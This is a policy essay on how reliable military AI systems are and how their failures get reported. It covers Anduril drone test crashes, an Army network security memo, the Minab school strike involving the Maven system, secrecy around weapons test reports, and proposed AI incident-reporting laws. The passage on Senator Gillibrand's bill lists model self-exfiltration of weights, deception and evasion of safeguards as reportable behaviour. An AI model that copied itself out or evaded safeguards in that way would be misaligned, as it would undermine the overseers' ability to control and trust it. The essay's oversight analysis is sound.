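In November 2025, one of Anduril's Altius drones nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground after an aircraft released it over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Another spiralled down in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary for both events. It also reports that an early model of the company's Ghost drone struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine, and that a newer Ghost X spun out of control near soldiers in Germany. dev.ua's *Miltech startup Anduril's autonomous weapon fails in combat testing* relays other incidents listed by the Wall Street Journal, including engine damage to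 an uncrewed jet on the ground and a 22-acre fire during a test of an anti-drone weapon.

In a long published response, Anduril admitted that "we do fail … a lot" but said journalists had picked a few bad moments from thousands of tests a year, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. It gave the example of an Altius launch tube that recoiled dangerously because of a software fault. Its engineers paused the demonstration, found the cause and flew the drone two days later. Anduril also said it had corrected the fault behind Ghost X's spin and that 13 Army units had flown the drone for more than 1,200 hours over the previous year.

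These facts are relevant, but they aren't enough to establish how reliable the drones are. Two crashes would be a failure rate of 1 per cent in 200 comparable flights, but 20 per cent in ten. Anduril told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not say how those flights had gone, and Reuters couldn't determine how many had failed.

Reports of successful tests require the same caution. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, reported in September 2026 that Altius drones had hit every target in live-fire tests, but it does not give the number of shots. Five hits from five shots would be compatible with a true hit rate as low as 55 per cent.

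### The Army's network memo

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control network, or NGC2, is meant to bring a unit's data, software and AI models together. Anduril led the team building a prototype, with Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, as a partner. In a memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for the prototype's security authorisation, wrote that the prototype had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Pomerleau made the memo public in the Breaking Defense article *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. According to Reuters (2025), Chiulli believed the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting, undetectable access to it. ExecutiveGov quotes another complaint from the memo,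 about a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Unlike the Patriot warnings, this one came from someone formally responsible for acting on it, and it came while the system was still a prototype. The Army told Breaking Defense that it had mitigated the risks. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's answer covered only its own platform, but Chiulli was also worried about other companies' applications running on the network.

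On 30 September, 25 days after the memo, Anduril praised the network's performance in a live-fire exercise on its website. That praise may have been accurate, but success in the exercise did not resolve Chiulli's concerns, because a network can pass orders to the guns quickly and still let an intruder read them.

By August 2026 the Army had a better answer to the complaint about missing oversight. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) quotes officials who said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joins the network, and that security teams keep scanning it in use. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June the Army had chosen Anduril to lead the network's common data layer. That choice could mean that the company had repaired the faults, or that the Army cared more about speed. A second assessment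 by Chiulli's office, even in summary, would help show which explanation is right.

### Is a failed trial a sign of bad engineering?

Anduril is right that a failed trial is weak evidence against an engineer. Testers are supposed to push equipment until something breaks, and a drone crash on an empty range does less harm than one in a war. If every crash counted against a company, its managers would choose easier tests. The launch-tube episode, as Anduril describes it, is an example of how testing should work.

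But the Army could have said much the same about Patriot in 1997, when a simulated engagement of friendly aircraft in an exercise harmed nobody. The Patriot effort deserves condemnation because the same error recurred in 2000, 2002 and 2003. A failure that recurs after people have reported it is much stronger evidence of bad engineering, or bad management, than even a spectacular first failure.

How people run a trial matters too. An ordinary software fault may have idled the boats in May 2025. The four sailors' complaint about safety violations and misleading guidance is more serious, because it concerns how the contractor treated the people working beside the boats. The capsizing of a support boat also suggests that nobody had prepared well enough for the drone to move unexpectedly.

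The argument that failures are normal is weakest once a company is selling the product as finished. Defense Tech Signals' newsletter *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet* argues that companies cannot market equipment as ready for battle and then excuse its faults as those of a prototype. Anduril has described Altius as battle-ready, and the Pentagon announced another purchase, worth up to $50 million, on the day of the Eglin demonstration. Part of that money was for testing and training, but the decision to spend it almost certainly did not depend on how the drone flew that day.

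Anduril replies that an "85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one too late. That can be true in a war like Ukraine's, where the company says it redesigned Ghost after soldiers used it under jamming. But it depends on the soldiers knowing which 15 percent is missing, and nobody had taught the Patriot crews where their otherwise very good weapon failed.

### What leaks can establish

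Leaked documents such as the Air Force summary, the sailors' report and Chiulli's memo are good evidence that a fault existed and that somebody knew about it by a certain date. None of the companies has said that the documents are fake. But they are poor evidence of how common a fault was, because people rarely leak records of uneventful flights and companies rarely publicise crashes. Outsiders therefore mostly see the worst results and the best ones.

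Leaks also tend to reveal a fault but not the response to it. For example, a memo from 5 September cannot show what engineers did afterward. Sources may also have motives. Anduril suspected that the critical stories shared the same sources, and the drone-boat companies were competing for larger contracts. A rival's employee can still tell the truth, but an explanation that rests on one unnamed person, as in the boat accidents, should remain provisional until the Navy publishes its findings.

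Early press reports about Patriot were right on the main point. Government Executive reported in July 2003 that the Army already knew Patriot's identification methods were unreliable, and the Defense Science Board later confirmed it. The press could not explain why the warnings had failed, and Hawley needed access to internal test reports and board findings to do so.

### What is known about AI error in the Iran campaign

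On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a US strike hit a school in Minab. Kane and Chaudhry report that it killed 156 people, including 120 children. Central Command was using the Maven Smart System with Anthropic's language model Claude, and the two generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Many people therefore suspected an AI error.

The published evidence points first to old data. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says the military had listed the building as a naval facility before it became a school. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the databases were not connected. According to Gizmodo, officials told the New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports the same view from its sources.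 All these officials were anonymous, and some may have had reasons to protect the software.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) recounts an October Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. This is consistent with the earlier reports, because software that correctly reads an outdated record will recommend the wrong building without misreading an image or inventing anything. But if Maven did recommend the site, AI had a part in the strike even though the original mistake was human. Public evidence neither shows nor rules out that a model itself made an error at Minab.

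Investigators may not have the records to establish what part AI played in a strike. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped to find the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. The Iran campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct.

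The Pentagon opened an investigation into the school strike in March and interviewed service members who took part. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), an article in the left-wing outlet Common Dreams, said that officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections. The report was still unpublished on 23 October, and outsiders could not tell whether Maven was ever supposed to find the analyst's 2019 note.

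## How much about test results can be made public?

Officials can keep a test result from the public on four grounds. Suppose testers find that a certain camouflage net makes the Army's drone miss tanks. The net's pattern and the share of tanks it hides may be classified. The testers' summary may carry a lesser restriction, and the training images that would explain the fault may belong to the contractor. If a drone crashed during the trial, its operator's statement to safety investigators may be privileged.

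| Kind of secrecy | What it covers | Who decides | Who may still see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information whose release would damage national security | Officials with authority to classify, and staff who apply their rulings | People with a clearance and a need to know, and the relevant committees of Congress |
| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Sensitive material that falls short of classification | The office that produces it; for weapons data in the testing office's annual report, the military services | Department staff, Congress, and others with an official purpose |
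| Proprietary data | A company's trade secrets, such as its training data | The company marks the data, and a contracting officer can challenge the marking | Government staff, within the rights the contract gives them |
| Safety privilege | Confidential statements and investigators' conclusions after a mishap | The service's safety authorities | Safety staff, and a few committee leaders under strict conditions |

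Hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, and they often classify too much. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) cites an Air Force notice that described high error rates and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. In October 2026 the deputy secretary ordered a trial of AI tools to manage sensitive information. Josh Wallin told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling but also spread mistakes faster.

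The controlled unclassified information (CUI) label is easier to apply than classification, but harder to justify. It restricts who may handle a document even though the contents are not secret in the usual sense. Officials still need a legal exemption to withhold the document from a freedom of information request.

### The annual report and its restricted edition

The testing office's main public disclosure is the annual report it must send to Congress. If that report is classified or controlled, section 139 requires the director to submit at the same time a version that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls" (quoted in Office of Senator Warren, 2026). POGO points to a second law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

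For decades the Pentagon's operational test office had put secret findings in classified reports and published the rest. In December 2021 its acting director, Raymond O'Toole, announced an edition containing controlled unclassified information (CUI) for Congress and the department, and a less detailed one for the public. He wanted the CUI edition to include details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021). The Pentagon's lawyers had told him that this edition would meet the legal duty to produce an unclassified report, though he conceded that Congress might think it broke the spirit of the law.

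O'Toole also said that the services, not his office, would decide what counted as CUI. This weakened the testers' freedom to report, because a service could keep the public from reading a finding about its weapon even if it could not change the finding.

Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* (2022) found that the public edition of January 2022 omitted details on 22 programmes. The entry on the Marine Corps' CH-53K helicopter, which had needed more than 100 technical fixes, described the aircraft and listed its tests but left out the results. The edition called an upgrade to the Air Force's operations centres effective and suitable without explaining why. It also withheld the full list of contractors for a cyber programme.

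Some omissions were easier to defend. The restricted edition covered how well the carrier *Gerald R. Ford*'s combat system could detect and defeat particular threats, which an enemy planning an attack would want to know.

A leak let readers compare the public and restricted editions' entries on the F-35. According to Air Force Times' *Pentagon says it will reopen weapons testing reports to public*, the public entry disclosed deficiencies that needed software changes, while the restricted one specified that they were in communications and navigation, cybersecurity and targeting. Breaking Defense (2022) judged that the restricted entry contained little that would surprise anyone who followed the fighter closely. This is only one entry of many, but it suggests that the services had restricted more than they needed to.

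After complaints from Congress, the office went back to a single public report in January 2023. Nickolas Guertin, by then the director, still defended the two editions but said that one report complied with "both the spirit and letter" of the law, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023). A year earlier, all the performance details for the Army's IVAS combat goggles had been restricted. Now the public could read that most soldiers in a 2022 test had reported symptoms such as nausea or eyestrain, that some could not tell friend from foe, and that troops did better with their existing equipment.

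### What the latest edition tells readers about AI

The fiscal 2025 edition, published in March 2026, has more than 370 pages. Its table of contents lists entries on 87 programmes or groups of programmes, while the oversight list has 173 systems.

| Work in the year | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 47 | 43 |
| Of these, evaluations of particular systems | 29 | 28 |
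| Individual test plans approved | 65 | 87 |

The earlier figures come from DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024. Output was higher than one would expect from the staff numbers, but the cuts came only in the last four months of fiscal 2025, and a count of approvals is weak evidence of how closely anyone read the plans.

None of the 87 entries has AI in its title, and none is about the Maven Smart System, though an entry on an aircraft or a command network can cover the AI inside it. In its general chapters, DOT&E mainly discusses the shortage of resources for testing AI. It wants staff who can measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, and simulated ranges for autonomous ones. It also plans to study which skills the department lacks after the "recent T&E workforce reductions". The office completed a report for the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack,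 but the annual report gives only its title and status. The executive summary contains no error rate for any AI system.

Earlier editions were similar. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that the fiscal 2024 edition described a lack of facilities, tools and expertise for testing against technologies such as AI. The January 2023 edition was more specific in at least one case, disclosing that the Air Force and the command that defends North America had put a Palantir data service called Warp Core into operation without any operational testing. A member of Congress could question an official about a named system much more easily than about a general shortage of expertise.

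On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Defense News reported that readers now need a Defense Department access card to open the reports. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from them.

That worry is reasonable in principle. Wallin described a similar "aggregate" effect, in which an enemy works out something sensitive from many harmless pieces. But any competent intelligence service will have copied the old reports years ago. POGO found that the files were still on the department's website on 17 August for anyone who knew the addresses, and it has since posted its own copies. Removing the links therefore inconveniences citizens and congressional staff far more than it does foreign intelligence services. The worry is more justified for future reports, though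 section 139 still requires an uncontrolled version of those.

### Who needs to know about the net?

The case for secrecy is stronger for the fault exposed by the camouflage net than for most faults in older weapons. An enemy who reads that a vehicle's armour is thin still needs a weapon that can hit it, but a net costs very little. Suppose the drone's software normally finds 90 tanks in 100 but only 20 in 100 under this net. Once the pattern is public, the enemy can put the net on every tank, and the software will then find only 20 in 100.

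But keeping the fault too secret is also dangerous. A platoon that knows nothing about the net may assume the road is empty because the screen is. Congress may pay for another thousand drones, and an ally may send its own into battle with the same fault. The enemy may discover the weakness anyway by capturing a drone and trying nets on it, and then the secrecy would only keep the Army's own troops from knowing.

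These groups do not all need the same information.

| Who | What they need | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Troops and allied users | The pattern, and when not to trust the software | Send a scout or use another sensor |
| Engineers | The images, the model version and the test conditions | Retrain the model and test it again |
| Defence committees | The miss rate, the number of drones in service, and the cost and date of a repair | Withhold money or demand a retest |
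| The public | That the drone performs poorly against camouflaged vehicles, and whether anyone has retested it | Ask why the Army is still buying it |

The camouflage pattern should stay secret while it still works against the drone. Saying publicly that camouflage is a problem gives the enemy only a weak hint, since armies already hide their tanks. If the drone were fooled by something nobody would think to try, such as a strip of tape on the turret, the public version would have to be vaguer. It could say that the drone failed against a cheap countermeasure without naming it.

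*POGO's Coalition Calls for Transparency in DOT&E’s Annual Weapons Testing Report*, a 2022 letter, argues that the report is useful to Congress largely because it is public. This answers the objection that the public doesn't need a version because the committees can read the restricted one. Members outside the defence committees and their staff also read the public report, and reporters can ask an Army secretary about a published finding. The evidence that publicity gets faults repaired is mostly anecdotal. Publication did not prompt the Army and Microsoft's agreement on improved versions of the IVAS goggles, for example, because they had already reached it when the damaging test results came out. But the Bradley's history shows that outside pressure can change a test programme against the service's wishes.

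Withholding a whole document is the hardest choice to defend. In June 2026 GAO finished its yearly review of the F-35, and the Pentagon ruled that it contained CUI and that none of it could be released. The four defence committees received it, but the public got only the title, according to South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). GAO had reviewed the programme every year since 2005, and a GAO director said that none of its acquisition reviews had been restricted for this reason before. The previous year's review reported that all 110 F-35s delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. Information about late deliveries is of little use to an enemy. If the new review also described weaknesses in combat, the Pentagon could have removed those passages.

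### Ways to release part of a result

A classified annex lets officials publish their conclusions while withholding sensitive details. This works only if the public part includes those conclusions. The public part of the 2022 CH-53K entry listed events but gave no judgement. For the drone, the public part should at least state whether the testing was adequate and whether the drone was effective.

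Officials can also delay release. The testing office classified its February 2024 report on the F-35's operational test and said only that the department "may decide" to publish a summary later, according to Capaccio in *F-35's capstone test report is stamped classified by Pentagon*. Pentagon leaders and members of the defence committees saw the results before the department approved full-rate production in March. The public had to wait until November, when POGO obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The report described poor reliability, guns that did not shoot straight and unresolved concerns about cyber defences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024).

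The report became public eight months after the decision it was meant to inform, and only because somebody asked for it. A fixed deadline for publication would be better. Security researchers who find a flaw in commercial software often give its maker about 90 days before they publish, and a similar limit could suit a classifier that engineers can retrain in weeks. The programme office should need outside approval to extend the deadline, or it could keep an unrepaired fault secret indefinitely. Before anyone published the pattern, the testers would also have to confirm that the new model finds tanks under the old net.

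Aggregate counts reveal less about any one weapon. In its latest annual report the testing office put its verdicts together like this:

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

An enemy learns almost nothing useful in battle from these numbers, but Congress doesn't learn much from them either. With only 11 systems, a result of 4 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 69 per cent, so the apparent fall in effectiveness may be due to chance. The figures also don't identify the systems that failed. Similar counts for AI would be more useful if the office separated target recognition from other uses and reported how many faults were still open after a year. But if it had tested only one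 targeting model, even an anonymous count would identify that model.

Outside reviewers with security clearances can examine the details and publish a judgement, as the Defense Science Board did for Patriot. They need both access and the freedom to publish. GAO had access in 2026, but the Pentagon's ruling kept GAO's F-35 findings from the public.

Allies that use the same equipment need direct notice, because they can't count on receiving even a restricted report. In September 2026 a British defence minister told Parliament that his ministry had not seen GAO's withheld review, though Britain flies the F-35 (Allison 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*). Canada, which plans to buy the fighter, would not say whether it had received a copy (Pugliese 2026, *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?*). Both countries may get technical warnings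 through the F-35 programme. Sharing is also risky, since an enemy might steal the pattern of the net from an ally with weak computer security. But the crew that a Patriot battery killed by mistake in March 2003 was British, so an ally can have as much at stake in a classifier's faults as the country that built it.

### Telling Congress about waivers

Section 1061 of the December 2025 defence act applies a partial-disclosure rule to autonomous weapons. When the deputy secretary waives the senior review under Directive 3000.09 for an urgent military need, the Secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified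 but may have a classified annex. The duty also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the department can't avoid it by rewriting the policy.

Suppose the Army wants a version of the drone that chooses and strikes tanks by itself, and the deputy secretary waives the review on 1 March. Congress must hear of the waiver by 31 March, but the Army could send the drone into combat on 2 March. The committees can't veto the waiver, and they need not be given any test results. The notice could explain the urgent need and fully describe the drone without mentioning the net or which tests the Army had skipped.

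Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law also doesn't require anyone to tell Congress when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and they propose requiring an update. An older law partly fills this gap by requiring annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons, including systems that received waivers, until the end of 2029. Section 1061 adds legal reviews to those reports, but a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in them. The Senate's draft of the next defence act would write a detailed policy on autonomous weapons into law, but it does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether they would continue.

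An unclassified notice may still not be public. Section 139 requires a version of the annual report without dissemination controls, but section 1061 has no such wording, so the department could mark a waiver notice as controlled unclassified information (CUI). It might also argue that the law on posting reports online does not apply because a notice is not a "report". Congress could settle both points by adding section 139's wording to section 1061 and requiring the department to publish the unclassified part of each notice.

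## What would a reporting system for military AI incidents need?

The law on waivers requires that Congress be notified when an autonomous weapon has skipped its review, but it does not cover the weapon's later errors. Deficiency reports and mishap investigations cover some of those errors, but neither has a proper place for an AI model's mistakes. In 2026, members of both chambers proposed separate rules for reporting them.

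The House proposal, section 1501 of the next annual defence bill (H.R. 8800), would create one reporting programme for the whole department. It comes from a subcommittee's draft of May 2026, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4656, would require companies that supply the most capable AI models to report thefts, tampering and worrying behaviour. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced it on 2 June.

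### Where the two bills stand

Neither measure appears to have become law by early December 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House committee considered the subcommittee drafts and other amendments on 4 June and voted 44–12 to send H.R. 8800 to the full House. The House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Members could offer 320 further amendments before that vote, so section 1501 may have changed since May.

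The Senate has its own defence bill, S. 4784. A vote to open debate on it failed 50–46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats were protesting against the war with Iran, according to ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026). LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists another attempt to bring up the bill on 27 July. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's version. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a draft spending bill, still cited the defence act by its Senate bill number. The delay is not unusual. Since the 1970s, Congress has finished the act an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, or in mid-November.

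The Senate sent Gillibrand's bill to its Armed Services Committee on the day she introduced it. Eight days later the committee approved S. 4784, which takes up a related idea. According to the committee's summary, S. 4784 would write the review of autonomous weapons and AI into law, with "a centralized incident reporting repository". The summary does not define an incident or identify who would report one. If section 1501 survived the House floor, negotiators will have to reconcile it with S. 4784.

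### What the House would count as an incident

Under section 1501, an event is a "covered AI incident" if an AI system does any of four things:

1. It causes unintended operational, safety or security harm. There is no minimum amount.
2. It operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits, even if nothing bad happens.
3. It materially degrades a mission, or the system's reliability, in real use or a realistic test.
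4. It behaves in a way that, in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, could have caused significant harm.

The second part works only if somebody has set limits. If the Army approves its tank-spotting drone without specifying where it may fly, the drone has no approved area to leave. The fourth part covers near misses. In its mishap rules, the department only asks units to consider recording these.

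The proposal defines a vulnerability separately from an incident, as an exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" that could materially affect a mission, compromise the system, create a safety risk or produce unintended behaviour. This lets testers report the drone's failure to detect tanks under the camouflage net as soon as they discover it, without waiting for an incident in which hidden tanks get past a platoon.

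Other proposals are narrower. Bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit to subvert the system. This definition covers the net if an enemy uses it to deceive the drone, but not the drone mistaking a tractor for a tank when no enemy is involved.

### What would happen to a report

The programme would cover faults in development, testing and operations. The Secretary would have to require "prompt" reporting to one designated official, but the text sets no deadline. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert for contractors by the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that the text also doesn't specify who must report. The duty could fall on the soldier who saw the fault, the programme office or the contractor. If the department doesn't settle this, each may assume that another has filed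 the report.

The official would put reports into a standard form, look for trends and send out alerts. The official would also classify each case as needing a response across the department, within one programme or only locally. For the first two groups, the official would coordinate whatever repairs, retests or restrictions the Secretary considers appropriate. A department-wide case would also require a written plan for correcting the fault, and somebody would have to confirm that its measures were in place before operations continued. The draft assigns no central response to local cases.

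The programme must include a way to quickly get logs, system data and information about the model. But the draft doesn't require the drone to record anything, and the department would also need contracts that entitle it to the data.

Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected process. The Secretary would report to the defence committees every year from 2027 to 2031, giving the number of reports in each group, the main trends and any recommended changes in testing or buying. These annual reports would have to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, but the draft does not require the department to publish them. The reporting programme has no end date, so it could continue after 2031 without the annual reports to Congress.

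### Three invented events

In the first event, the drone's software labelled a lorry a missile launcher, and the operator rejected the label. The mistake harmed nobody, and one wrong label hardly degrades a mission. But a tired operator could foreseeably have fired, so the event is a near miss, which the definition covers.

In the second event, a planning tool recommends striking a warehouse that the military's records list as an ammunition store. The owner turned it into a clinic two years ago. An officer approves the strike, and patients die. The software read the record correctly, so a military service could argue that the outdated record, not the AI, caused the deaths. Others could answer that the tool contributed to the deaths if it presented an old record as a firm recommendation. The definition requires that an AI system "causes" the harm. "Causes or contributes to" would be better,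 because investigators of a strike like the one on the school in Minab could disagree for months about whether an AI system caused the harm.

The third event is hard to notice. After an update, the drone's software finds 80 of every 100 tanks in snow, down from 90. Nothing crashes, and operators see no obvious error because a missed tank doesn't appear on the screen.

| Event | Harm | Outside limits | Degraded mission | Near miss | Likely result |
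|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator rejects a false launcher | No | Only if the approval limits such errors | No | Yes | Caught, if the operator reports it |
| Strike on the clinic | Disputed | Only if the approval requires current records | Disputed | Disputed | Depends on the reading of "causes" |
| Update finds fewer tanks in snow | Hard to trace | Only if the approval sets a detection rate | Yes, if somebody can prove it | Possibly | Missed for some time |

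The third event is the best argument for collecting results centrally. Suppose a unit holds an exercise with 20 tanks in the snow. The old software would find 18 of them on average. The new version has a 21 per cent chance of finding 18 or more, so the unit could easily conclude that nothing had changed. Across ten such exercises, the old version would find about 180 of 200 tanks, and the new one would have less than one chance in 1,000 of finding that many. By combining the results, the official could detect a fault that no single unit could prove, but only if units report ordinary results as well as complaints.

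### What Gillibrand's bill would require of companies

S. 4656 would require incident reports from companies that supply a "frontier" model, meaning a general-purpose or other large-scale model that the Secretary has designated as significant for national security. The bill lists seven kinds of incident. The first is the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The bill also covers a model that tries on its own to copy its weights out of the company's systems.

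Three other kinds concern foreign attempts to infiltrate a company, compromises of its supply chain, and tampering with training data, prompts or safety filters. Companies would have 72 hours from discovery to make an initial report on any of these four. They would have seven days for serious security weaknesses and for "materially concerning model behavior" that they had not previously disclosed to the department. Such behaviour includes deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised action and a marked increase in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The seventh kind is anything else the Secretary decides is necessary, and the bill sets no deadline for reporting it.

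The Secretary would have to add this duty to existing contracts within 90 days of the act becoming law. New contracts would have to include it after 30 days, but the guidance explaining what to report would not be due until day 90. A company could therefore have this duty for two months before receiving any official examples of a reportable incident.

The two proposals cover largely different problems. The theft of a model's weights might not count as an incident under the House definition, because the thief causes the harm, not the AI system. S. 4656 would probably not cover the false launcher, because the company that trained the drone's recognition software may not supply a frontier model.

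Congress would also learn of incidents sooner under S. 4656. The Secretary would have seven days after receiving a company's report to notify the armed services committees, so they could learn of stolen weights within ten days of discovery and of worrying behaviour within 14. Under the House proposal, almost two years might pass before Congress learned of an event that happened just after an annual report. S. 4656 does contain a drafting error. Its deadline for notifying Congress refers to reports under the subsection on guidance instead of the one on companies' reports.

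The list of recipients is a bigger weakness. A company's report would go first to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the removal of barriers to AI adoption. Copies would go to the contracting officer, the Chief Digital and AI Office, Cyber Command and several others. The bill doesn't name the testing office or the service test agencies, though the Secretary could add them. The people who need to repeat a test might therefore never learn that the model's behaviour had changed. The contracting officer needs to know but can also help decide whether the company gets more work, so the company has a reason to interpret "material" narrowly.

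### Why pilots report to NASA

Aviation has the best-known reporting system that includes near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed it. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's pilots.

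The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and can suspend their licences, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that the programme would work better if NASA received and analysed the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with FAA funding.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. Analysts read the report, call the reporter if they need to know more, then stamp the strip with a date and return it as proof of filing. They remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database, and they alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards. But NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

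The FAA also offers limited immunity, on conditions set out in its advisory circular on the programme. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it does not impose a fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly. The pilot must also have filed a report within ten days and have no violation on record from the previous five years.

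This gives pilots a reason to report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that radar may have recorded it and that the stamped strip could save their licence. A rule against reprisals only promises that reporting won't leave them worse off. NASA's role makes the offer easier to believe because the FAA never receives reporters' names and so can't misuse them.

The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. This number doesn't show how much NASA's independence contributes, because immunity also encourages reporting and many reports arrive through airlines' own programmes. But the FAA had already offered immunity when it handed the work to NASA, which suggests that the FAA saw trust as a separate problem.

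| | Aviation system | House section 1501 | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, a separate agency | An official chosen by the Secretary | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Who reports | Aviation workers, voluntarily | Unspecified for required reports; staff and contractors may use the protected process | Suppliers of designated frontier models |
| Deadline | Ten days to qualify for immunity | "Prompt" | 72 hours or seven days for most kinds |
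| Protection | Names removed, and no penalty for many honest mistakes | No reprisal by the department for the report alone | None for the person who reports |
| Who learns the results | Anyone, through a public database | Defence committees, yearly | Armed services committees, after each incident |

### Adapting the model to the military

An operator who approves an AI system's "launcher" label without looking at the picture is in much the same position as a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude. Limited immunity would let the operator admit the lapse if nobody was hurt. The immunity would not cover deliberate misconduct or deaths, just as aviation's does not cover crimes or accidents. The system would therefore mostly collect near misses, the events the military's existing channels are most likely to lose.

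The military has no obvious equivalent of NASA. A federally funded research centre would have cleared staff but could lose its contract, as the 2025 cuts showed. The civilian standards institute is more independent. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill under which the institute would run a voluntary programme for AI flaws, with common definitions and a national database. The programme could help the military with commercial models it shares with civilian users. It would be less suited to a classified targeting system unless the institute also got secure facilities and authority to receive military reports.

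A research centre with its own line in the budget would be a reasonable compromise. It would receive the reports, remove the names, and send every report to the testing office, which would use them to decide what to retest. An official inside the department would order the repairs.

Published frameworks for AI incidents are more useful for designing the form. The OECD distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to incidents. The House definition counts both as incidents, so an annual total of 500 could mean two deaths and 498 rejected labels, or the reverse. The form should therefore record actual and potential harm separately.

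S. 4656 has a good list of what a company should report, including the model affected, the dates, the suspected cause, the effect on missions and the action taken. Companies need to supply only what they know at the time and can add the rest later. For errors in use, a report would also need the exact input, the software's answer and what the operator did with that answer.

### What a count of reports can't show

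Suppose the department receives 50 reports of false launchers in one year and 100 in the next. If people reported one event in ten in the first year, and a new immunity rule persuaded them to report four in ten in the second, then the number of events fell from 500 to 250 even though the number of reports doubled.

The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. To get an error rate, the official would also need to know how often troops used the system. The 250 events would be an error rate of 2.5 per cent over 10,000 uses but 0.25 per cent over 100,000. NASA warns users of its database that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. The House proposal would require the number of reports but not the number of uses, so Congress couldn't calculate a rate from those figures.

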